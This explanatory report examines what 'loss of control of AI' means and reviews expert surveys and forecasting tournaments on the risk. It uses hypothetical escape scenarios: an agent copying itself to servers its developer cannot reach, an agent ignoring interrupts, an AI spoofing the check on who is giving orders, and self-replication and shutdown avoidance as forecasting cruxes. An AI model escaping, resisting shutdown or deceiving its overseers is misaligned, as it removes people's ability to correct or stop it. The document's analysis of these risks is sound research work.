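# Loss of control of AI: whose control, and over which systems

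## Who loses control, and over what

Researchers, companies and governments discuss loss of control as a risk of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In its broadest sense, the phrase means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Writers use it for events ranging from a program ignoring its user for a few minutes to the extinction of humanity, and they often do not specify who loses control or of which systems.

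Take the sentence "there is a 10% chance that we lose control of AI". It has at least four readings:

- One company cannot stop one of its models (a model is the trained program behind a chatbot or similar product).
- None of the companies that train the most capable models can control its own models.
- A government orders a company to shut a model down and cannot enforce the order.
- Some AI system keeps running, and no person or organization anywhere can stop it.

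Suppose an agent, meaning a model set up to take actions over many steps, copies itself to rented servers that its developer cannot get into. One company has lost control of one model. The industry as a whole has not lost control if the other companies still control their models, and neither governments nor humanity have lost it if the police can make the hosting firm cut the power. Or suppose a company defies a shutdown order and moves its computers abroad. A government has lost control, but the model still does exactly what the company tells it. Two forecasters could therefore both give "loss of control" a 10% chance and hold very different views, because one means a single company's failure and the other means a system that nobody can stop.

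### Five parts of a claim

A full claim about loss of control has five parts: the person or body that loses control (the controller), the systems it loses control over, the ability it loses, how long the loss lasts and how hard it is to reverse, and the resulting harm.

People usually take control of an AI system to mean the ability to direct it, modify it and stop it, and it is possible to have some of these abilities without the others. A model may follow instructions badly and still switch off at once. A hospital that rents a model over the internet can instruct it and stop using it, but never had the means to retrain it. Directing a system can also mean several things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) starts from a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a system may obey orders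 to the letter, apply common sense to them, work out what the person giving them intends, or act without orders on what it believes people would approve of. The paper defines loss of control as a failure of common-sense or intention-based control, so that developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" the system. Under this definition, a model that keeps surprising its developer is out of control even if the off switch works.

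*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the damage). A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. A "strict" loss, such as one that causes human extinction, is permanent and as severe as possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead makes permanence part of the definition of loss of control, requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Harm needs to be stated separately from loss of control, because a model can do a lot of harm by following a criminal's instructions, and a model that disobeys its instructions may do none.

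The discussion below focuses mostly on who holds control and which systems are covered, because both change from one text to the next with little notice. Stix and colleagues collect several definitions of loss of control. One, from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, refers to the rules and intentions of "human designers or operators". Another, from a policy plan by the firm Gladstone, concerns a system that "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". One company's misbehaving product could meet the senators' definition but fall far short of Gladstone's. Stix and colleagues compare the definitions by how capable the AI has to be, whether they refer to control or oversight, and whether people can get control back, but not by whose control it is.

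### Two scales

Controllers range from a single user to everyone.

| Controller | What losing control could look like |
|---|---|
| A user | A woman tells an agent to stop deleting her files and it carries on. Its developer could halt it. |
| One developer | An agent copies its model to outside servers that the developer cannot reach. The owner of the servers can. |
| All leading developers | The model runs on machines that none of them owns or can get into. A court can still order the owner to unplug them. |
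| One state | A government orders a shutdown, but the model runs in a country whose government wants to keep it. |
| All states | A group runs a model in hiding and no government can find it. The group could switch it off at any time. |
| Everyone | No person or organization, alone or together with others, can direct, correct or stop the system. |

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's side, but they point out that a model that faithfully pursues its developer's aims may leave its users with less control. For instance, it may refuse users' instructions that conflict with its training.

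The other scale is how many systems are out of control. The smallest case is one instance, or running copy, of a model, such as a coding agent that ignores an interrupt while thousands of other copies respond. The next is a model with all its copies. This case matters when the fault is in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, because every copy shares them. A company could lose control of all its models together if an intruder, human or AI, locked its staff out of its data centers. Control could also be lost over a class of systems, such as every model whose weights anyone can download, or every model above some level of ability. Taken literally, "all AI" includes spam filters and chess programs, but hardly anyone who warns of losing control of AI expects to lose control of those.

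### Which claims imply which

If nobody can control a system, then neither its developer nor any user or government can. But a developer can lose control of a system that someone else can still control, as when an agent escapes its developer but the firm hosting it can shut it down. Similarly, if all states or all leading developers have lost control, then each member of that group has. A developer's loss of control does not imply a state's, or the reverse. A government may have no power over a model that its developer controls, or may be able to seize one that its developer cannot control.

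Even if no single state can stop a system, several might be able to do so together, each by raiding the data centers on its own territory. The claim that "nobody can stop it" is therefore much weaker than it sounds unless it also rules out joint action.

"The company has lost control of its model" can mean that the company cannot stop *any* copy, or that there is *at least one* copy it cannot stop. Speakers tend not to say which they mean. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies and one escapes. It can still stop the other 999, but it can no longer shut down the model, if that means stopping every copy. In the "at least one" sense, losing control of that copy already counts as losing control of the model, of the company's models as a group and, absurdly, of all AI. In the "any" sense, losing control of a group implies losing control of everything in it, so a company that cannot stop any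 of its models cannot stop any copy of them either. Someone who concludes from "a copy escaped" that "they have lost control of AI" has usually switched between the two senses.

These relations also constrain probabilities. Someone who sees a 10% chance that some company's model ends up beyond anyone's control must see at least a 10% chance that some company loses control of one of its models. If they start instead from a 10% chance that some company loses control, they can conclude only that the chance of a model ending up beyond anyone's control is at most 10%.

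"Each" and "some" invite a subtler mistake. Compare two sentences:

1. Each company has some system that it cannot control.
2. There is some system that no company can control.

Let L(c, s) mean "company c cannot control system s". Sentence 1 is then ∀c ∃s L(c, s), "for every company there is a system it cannot control", and sentence 2 is ∃s ∀c L(c, s), "there is a system that no company can control". Sentence 2 implies sentence 1, but sentence 1 does not imply sentence 2. Suppose there are two companies, and company A controls only its own model a, while company B controls only its own model b. Sentence 1 is true because A cannot control b and B cannot control a. Sentence 2 is false because each model is controlled by the company that owns it. This is the normal state of a competitive industry in which nothing has gone wrong.

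People who say something like sentence 1 probably mean that each company has lost control of its own model. That would be alarming, but it neither implies sentence 2 nor follows from it. If A and B both lose control of their own models, but each rents its servers from the other, then each can switch off the other's model and sentence 2 is false. If A loses control of its model, B keeps control of its own, and B can do nothing about A's, then sentence 2 is true even though B has had no failure.

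That last case is the realistic one. A developer rarely has any means of reaching a rival's model, so a model that escapes its own developer's control is usually beyond every other developer's control too. A single failure at one firm can therefore make it true that "no AI company can control this system", even though the phrase suggests a failure across the industry.

### What control is

So far this report has used the word "control" without defining it, which is common in the literature, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). That paper defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. The goal must not be something that is certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Attaining it by luck is not enough either, so nobody controls an honest lottery by buying a ticket.

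Control in this sense requires four things: the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to handle the surrounding conditions (a heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks this); and parts whose goals fit the goals of the whole. In the running example of a delivery company, a driver who steals the truck and the parcels is in control because he achieves the goal he set, while his employer has lost control of the delivery. The company can still deliver after losing one truck by sending another, but it may not be able to if it loses most of its drivers to an earthquake. Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to *who* has it and at what *level*, and they apply this to individuals, to organized groups such as firms and governments, and to humanity. "Level" here refers to the rank of a goal, from daily operations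 up to ideals, and not to the number of AI systems in scope.

Under this definition, people can lose control through AI that does exactly what its operator asks. For example, courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence become less able to do their work, even though nobody has lost the power to switch off a model. The paper accepts that loss of control in this sense is common and has long been possible. The definition is therefore too broad for a forecast about AI systems, because the forecast would already be true when it was made. Under a narrower definition that fits inside this one, people control a model if they can set goals for what it does, including the goal that it stop, and reliably achieve them.

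Safety engineers work with something close to that narrower notion. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method of hazard analysis from safety-critical industries. The method distinguishes a controller, which makes decisions and issues commands, from a controlled process, which receives the commands and sends back information. The controller chooses each command based partly on its beliefs about the state of the process. With an AI service, the controller might be the provider's staff, and the commands might include new standing instructions for the model or an emergency shutdown. Control can fail because the staff give no command, the wrong one, or the right one too late. It can also fail because the AI does not carry out a correct command. In one scenario, the AI manipulates the check on who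 is giving orders so that its real controller looks like an impostor.

Anyone who draws such a diagram must decide what goes in each box, and those decisions are missing from the 10% sentence. The method also allows for layers, with managers above the operators and regulators above the managers, so one layer can lose control of a system while another keeps it. The study, however, analyzes only the simplest arrangement, a human controller over a process that contains AI, during normal operation. Barrett and colleagues set aside the higher layers and list systems in which "no single controller exists" among the cases they have not yet fully addressed.

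That is a serious gap for the largest claims, because AI systems can lack a single controller without being out of control. Thousands of firms may each run and control their own copy of the same model, while nobody can stop all the copies. If nobody ever could, then strictly speaking nobody has lost control of the whole.

### Whether there was any control to lose

Some writers say the same of humanity and technology in general. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the computer scientist Edward A. Lee argues that technology evolves in something like a Darwinian way, with humans as the source of mutations, so people have much less control over the results than they think. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), he raises the possibility that people and machines are evolving together and that we "therefore never really had control". In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned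 AI*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that nobody decided, over the past ten thousand years, that farming should displace hunting and gathering, that states should grow more complex or that slavery should become common. If humanity did not choose these changes, he argues, it is odd to warn that AI will take away its control of the future.

The objection that nobody chose agriculture is a good one against the claim that humanity as a whole could lose control over the course of history. It doesn't apply to a company's control over its own model. An engineer who could shut a model down yesterday and can't today has lost some control over it.

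Even at the scale of humanity, the argument works only if control is all or nothing. Chin and colleagues agree that total control is an illusion but hold that partial control is real. In their example, a shepherd with a dog does not command each sheep but still has meaningful control of the flock. For humanity, they point to the ozone layer, which began to recover after people noticed it was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban. Lee himself suggests in *The Coevolution of Humans and Machines* (2020) that accepting how little control people have may lead to more effective policies, which presupposes that policies can have effects.

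The objection is still right that a claim about losing control needs a baseline. Anyone who says that everyone will lose control of AI should be able to name something that people can do now, separately or together, but could not do afterwards. One example is switching off every data center that runs a particular model, which people can do now only if somebody knows where all those data centers are.

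## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Some of the most quoted probabilities of losing control of AI come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. In 2022 and 2023 it asked one group of researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group how likely a human failure to control AI is to cause the same thing, and the median answer was 10%. It is odd that the second figure is higher, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI could lead to such an outcome.

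### How the surveys worked

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses (17%). For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it invited authors from six conferences and journals and offered them $50 each. About 18,500 of the email addresses it found worked, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question.

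Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they gave most questions to random subsets of respondents, partly to keep the survey short and partly to find out how much the wording mattered. The questions about extinction came in several versions, and each respondent answered at most one of them.

All versions concern the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, respondents give the probability that "future AI advances" will cause it. In the control version, the cause is instead "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third version, new in 2023, repeats the general one but adds a deadline of 100 years. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*,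 gives the results for both years:

| Version | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 |
| General, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

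### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

If humanity dies out because nobody could control an AI system, then AI advances have caused human extinction. But AI advances could also cause extinction without anyone losing control of the AI, for example if a government used obedient AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. So anyone who gives the outcome a 10% probability in the control version of the question should give it at least 10% in the general version.

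Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the control answer was "weirdly more" than the general one. Grace suggested that this might just be because different people answered the two questions, and because the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

The first part of that suggestion is true: no individual contradicted themselves, since nobody answered both questions. But random assignment makes the groups alike except for luck, so the explanation works only if luck could produce a gap this big. From the standard deviations in the table, the standard error of the difference between the 2023 means is √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 percentage points. The actual difference is 3.2 points, roughly 2.7 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. For 2022, the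 gap is 4.8 points and the standard error is 2.7, which luck would produce about 8% of the time. Chance was a reasonable guess when Grace made it, with about 150 answers to each question, but it became a poor one when a much larger survey found the same thing.

The second part of the suggestion is better supported. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and a median can jump from one to the other. In 2023, 47% of the general group and 51% of the control group gave an answer of 10% or more. (The text of the paper has "greater than 10%", but that cannot be right for the control group, since at most half of a group's answers can be above its median.) That four-point difference was enough to double the median, so "twice as likely" is a bad summary. But rounding does not explain why the mean rose too, or why the middle half of the answers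 spanned 29 percentage points in the control group and only 19 in the general group.

AI Impacts also mentioned the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture. "AI advances" brings no particular picture to mind, whereas machines that people cannot control are a familiar story. The results for the deadline version fit this explanation. A deadline narrows the general question just as a named cause does, but it adds nothing to imagine, and in that group the mean fell, as it logically should, from 16.2% to 14.4%. The drop is small enough to be chance, so it is only weak evidence.

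Naming a vivid cause could also remind people of it. Some people in the general group may never have thought about loss of control, and would have given higher answers if the question had mentioned it. The survey results can't show whether the general answers are too low for this reason, or the control answers are too high because the description merely made loss of control feel more likely.

Or perhaps the two groups were answering different questions. Respondents may have read the control version as a conditional, meaning "if humans cannot control advanced AI, how likely is disaster?" That probability can be much higher than the general one without any inconsistency. Alternatively, the word "control" could change what people count as the outcome. Someone who reads the general version may think mainly of extinction, while someone who has just read about an inability to control AI may count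 that inability itself as permanent and severe disempowerment, and so answer with something close to the probability of losing control. AI Impacts acknowledges in its methodology FAQ that it does not know how respondents divide the probability between literal extinction and disempowerment, and that the two may bring different causes to mind.

The gap in means is unlikely to be due to chance, and the data show why the medians exaggerate it. The data cannot distinguish between vividness, reminding and misreading as explanations, because each person answered only one version of the question and AI Impacts did not define the terms. Asking the same people both questions would help, as would asking for the general probability first and then having respondents divide it among causes.

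The three-point difference between the two wordings is not large by this survey's standards, so it is weak evidence of what researchers believe about control. All respondents also had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, assuming someone builds it. In 2023, the mean for the worst option, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 9%. This is lower than the general version's 16.2%, even though the option should cover nearly everything in the general version and assumes that the AI exists. Answers about timing varied even more with the wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116.

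AI Impacts cautiously concludes that researchers as a whole put the general risk at 5% or higher, because one group gave a median of 5% for the outcome ever happening and others gave 5% or more for narrower versions of the question. This reasoning is sound, but it could go further. If the group asked about control understood its question as AI Impacts intended, then at least half of its members are committed to a general risk of 10% or more, and the headline number should have been 10%.

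### Whose inability, and which systems

"Human inability" could refer to the company that trained the system, to governments, or to every person and organization acting together. "Future advanced AI systems" could mean one system, most of them or all of them. AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire does not clarify either phrase. It has an optional box for comments on how respondents interpreted the question, but it does not define control or specify how advanced a system has to be.

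AI Impacts was more careful elsewhere in the same project. In 2023 it asked whether "at least some" of the best AI systems in 2043 would have certain traits, such as taking actions to gain power. The phrase "at least some" specifies how many systems the question is about. An earlier survey of people working on long-term AI risk, listed in AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), specified whose wishes were at stake. It asked about a much worse future resulting from AI systems not doing what "the people deploying them" wanted or intended. Each question needed only a few words to specify one of these things, though neither specified both.

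The three versions of the control question below keep the outcome from the surveys but refer only to stopping a model (halting every copy of it), because that is the simplest part of control to check.

1. What is the probability that a leading developer's model causes this outcome while that developer is unable to stop it?
2. What is the probability that a leading developer's model causes this outcome while nobody, alone or together with others, is able to stop it?
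3. What is the probability that a leading developer's model causes this outcome while nobody, alone or together with others, is able to stop *any* leading developer's model?

The general question should get the highest answer, followed by versions 1, 2 and 3 in that order, though some answers may be equal. Suppose thieves steal a model and use it to start a war that destroys humanity. The developer cannot stop the model but the thieves can, so this counts under version 1 only. If a single model escapes everyone's control and kills everyone while rival companies still control theirs, that counts under versions 1 and 2 but not 3. A respondent who answered 10% to AI Impacts' question may have had any of the three versions in mind.

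The choice of controller probably matters less here than in a question about loss of control alone. Anyone able to stop a model that was killing everyone would usually try. People may therefore give similar answers to versions 1 and 2, at least if they think theft and deliberate misuse are minor risks.

The 10% is an estimate of the probability that humans will be unable to control AI *and* that this will lead to extinction or something similar. Neither the original nor any of these versions gives the probability of losing control alone. A researcher might be nearly certain that some company will lose control of some model, expect the results to be mild, and answer 1%. The surveys therefore give at most a lower bound on the probability of losing control, and even that depends on what each respondent took "human inability" to mean.

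### From survey to headline

AI Impacts itself left out disempowerment when it put the control question under the heading "Extinction from human failure to control AI" on its page of results for 2022. Headlines about the 2023 survey left it out too. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

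Some reports then combined the two questions. A photo caption in Gizmodo credited "some researchers" with a probability of 10% or more that "humans will be unable to control AI systems causing human extinction". A reader could easily take this as a 10% chance that people will be unable to control AI. The "some researchers" were about half of those who answered the question. Another news story reported a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. It paired the median from the general version with the cause named in the control version, which had a median of 10%.

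IFLScience called the 5% a mean, but the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts warned against a different mistake in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, explaining that a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes does not mean that 5% of researchers expect them. These examples do not show how common each error was in the press, but a question that named the controller and the systems would have been harder to misreport.

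### Criticism and defense

The critics quoted by Scientific American objected mostly to the survey's premise and to who took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He argued that the survey approached AI from the perspective of people who fear doom, and that some questions required respondents to assume that AI better than humans at everything will be built. The question with five possible long-run effects does require this assumption, but the extinction questions do not. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. This objection is harder to answer, since the median respondent was expected to need only about 15 minutes for the whole 2022 survey.

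Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Other critics noted that AI Impacts has taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on the dangers of AI. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

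AI Impacts has good evidence against the charge that worried people produced the headline number. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. The strongest evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, according to AI Impacts. Mitchell was right about who replies, since researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average researcher invited. But those who did take part were about as likely as respondents overall to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance (59% compared with 58%). Most of the people invited never replied, and comparisons among those who did cannot fully rule out that the rest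 held different views.

A larger or more representative sample would estimate the average answer more precisely, but it would not show how respondents interpreted the control question. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, came closest to raising this problem. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The control question does name a cause, but one so broad that it covers both an escaped model and a government too weak to enforce its own laws.

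### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its FAQ. The 2022 and 2023 surveys recorded what researchers thought before AI agents could do a day's work on their own. Later surveys have mostly reused the general question or investigated the reasons for people's answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried about catastrophe. If this is right, experts may also differ in what they understand by "control", which is another reason for surveys to define the term.

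*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer to an adapted version of the general question was in the 40–60% range, far above the 2023 median of 5% among AI researchers. The comparison cannot show how much opinion has changed, because the audience had chosen to attend, the adapted question added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", respondents picked from ranges instead of entering a number, and AI had advanced a good deal in the meantime. The adapted question also does not single out loss of control.

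*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) does ask about control, but it surveyed language models instead of people. It put AI Impacts' general question to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability and then chose the most likely main cause from four categories. Almost all chose "loss of control over AI (rogue AI)". Language models learn from what people write, so this may reflect how often people write about rogue AI more than how likely it is. The category also doesn't specify who loses control or over which systems. One advantage over the earlier surveys is that each model gives a total probability before picking a cause, so loss of control can't come out as more likely than the total risk that includes it.

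## Forecasting tournaments and public forecasting questions

AI Impacts used the word "control" in one of its questions, but most forecasting questions about the dangers of AI leave it out. They are about how many people AI will kill or how much damage it will do, so the same answer can result from a system escaping its developer or from a system following a murderer's instructions.

### The LEAP panel in 2026

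The newest large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs forecasting tournaments, regularly surveys this panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the American public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

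One question was whether an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031.

Another question was about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths. The panel answered separately for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

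| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts' overall figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Scenario questions like these are easy to misreport. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how an earlier LEAP report presented predictions of how panelists would vote in 2030 as if they were probabilities of rapid progress.

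Neither event, as the institute describes it, requires a loss of control, and the forecasters' views on what might cause the smaller event confirm this. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon ranked lower. A cyberattack could come from an AI agent that is out of control or from criminals whose agent is following their instructions. An error in power grid software could kill 50 people even if the operators find it and switch the system off within the hour.

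So the forecasts give little information about the chance of losing control. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2050 can't consistently give more than 2% to a loss of control that kills a tenth of humanity by then. But they could still think milder losses of control very likely, or even expect AI systems to end up running the world without killing many people. Unlike answers to the AI Impacts control question, the forecasts also don't set a minimum for the chance of losing control, because misuse could account for all of the expected deaths.

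The meaning of "directly caused by AI" could also broaden over time. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario. Some forecasters who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If they are right, a war or a pandemic in 2070 might count as an AI catastrophe mainly because AI is involved in everything by then. Others on the panel rejected this argument and treated non-AI risks as substantial in their own right.

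One Wave 9 question specifies both a set of public bodies and the systems they act on. It asks when the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Soon afterwards, on June 12, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, but the institute did not count the order because Anthropic had already released the models. The question covers only whether a government orders a restriction, so a yes would not show that the government could enforce it against a company that refused to comply.

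In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also launched a dashboard on which AI models make new forecasts every week. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard covers total catastrophic risk, AI-related catastrophes, biological risk, cyber risk and other harms from AI. It groups risks by type of harm, so a theft by criminals and a theft by an escaped AI agent would both count as cyber risk.

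### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute had asked about AI catastrophe in much the same way four years earlier, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, made forecasts alone and in teams, wrote their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

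A catastrophe again meant that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. A summary that the researcher Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among the AI experts. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

Two people could differ this much because they disagree about how capable AI will become, whether anyone will lose control of it, or how many people would die as a result. A single question about deaths combines all three. Superforecasters in the tournament more than quadrupled their extinction forecasts when they assumed that AI would reach roughly human-level or economically transformative ability by 2070, which suggests that expectations about capability explain some of the difference. They may also have expected AI to progress too slowly. Todd (2026), in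 *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had. This only partly discounts the superforecasters' low figures, because someone can be wrong about the speed of progress and right about how hard it is to kill 800 million people.

### Skeptical and concerned forecasters

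The institute then tried to find the underlying disagreements between the two camps. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) worked with 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. They read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

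The collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years. This is much narrower than AI Impacts' outcome, which also includes permanent and severe disempowerment. If AI systems took over every government and kept eight billion people fed but permanently powerless, AI Impacts' respondents would presumably count it, but it would not meet the collaboration's definition.

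The two groups were closer on other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics gave a 30% probability, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being.

The median year by which participants expected AI to replace humans as the "primary force" shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. This question comes closer than anything else in the study's summary to asking about control by humanity as a whole. The concerned group seems to have distinguished this shift from catastrophe, since its median estimate of the chance of extinction or collapse by 2100 was only 20%. But "primary force" is ambiguous. AI that does nearly all the world's work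 on people's orders might count as the primary force even if people could still stop it.

One of the best cruxes also concerned whether control could fail. It was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that such demonstrations would shift their views. However, no single question was expected to shift views very much, and one of the top cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

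The institute admits that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad, and that a better definition would make forecasts on the question more useful. Its researchers originally wanted to count an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, but they struggled to write satisfactory resolution criteria. One could instead ask whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill people if they wanted to. This captures the idea of a takeover quite well, but someone would still have to judge what those systems could do, perhaps in a peaceful and prosperous year.

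### Why the questions count deaths

People often find out whether they can control something only when they try. If a company never tries to shut down a model, outsiders may never learn whether it could have. If it tries and fails, it has good reasons not to disclose the failure. Deaths are easier to count, and many people outside the company can count them.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. They then wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers and printed many of them next to the experts' original ideas, so readers can see how talk of control was turned into questions.

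One expert suggested that the question cover at least 10,000 deaths from "an unforeseen accident or malicious actor (including the AI itself)". The finished question omits this list of causes and requires only that AI cause the deaths of 10,000 people within a year.

Another expert imagined AI systems with lethal power over the physical world, for instance after the "loss of human control of military stuff", and an inadequate policy response. The forecasting question based on this scenario keeps a limited reference to control. AI must kill more than a million people within a year, and a panel must find that no humans with "at least nominal control" over the AI's decisions intended this. A panel must also find, within two years, that the world's response has made little difference to the risk of a repeat. These conditions could be met even if the humans in charge could have stopped the system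 at any moment but were not paying attention.

A third expert worried about large numbers of people being "locked out of control of their own destiny" by AI. One way the finished question can resolve yes is if AI systems keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a liberal democracy's national election by 2030. This condition concerns citizens losing control over their own affairs, so it would be met if a government used AI to purge the electoral rolls, even if the government fully controlled the AI.

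The researchers asked eight superforecasters how much the answer to each question would change their view of extinction risk, and scored the questions against a hypothetical one that would settle the matter. The question about a million deaths scored 6.34% of that maximum and the one about citizens 3.55%, while the best of the popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. The sample is small, but the answers suggest another reason to ask about deaths. McCaslin and colleagues found that superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm, whereas experts also cared about whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions.

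Counting deaths still requires a lot of judgment about what caused them. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that users write, a market on 1,000 deaths blamed on AI would resolve yes if deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars reached that number over the years, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* explains "cause" partly in terms of who is legally or morally at fault. Courts normally find people and companies at fault, so it is unclear when, if ever, the AI itself would count as the cause.

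The practical case for counting deaths is good but weaker than it looks, because McCaslin and colleagues already rely on panels to judge intentions and policy responses. If a question needs a panel anyway, the panel could also decide whether a company was able to stop its model. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" for questions that cannot be resolved any other way.

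### Three public questions

Anyone can forecast on Manifold or on Metaculus, which combines its users' probabilities. Three kinds of question on these platforms are often relevant to loss of control: whether AI will cause a specified amount of damage, whether a "rogue" AI will kill people, and whether developers will shut down a system that seeks power.

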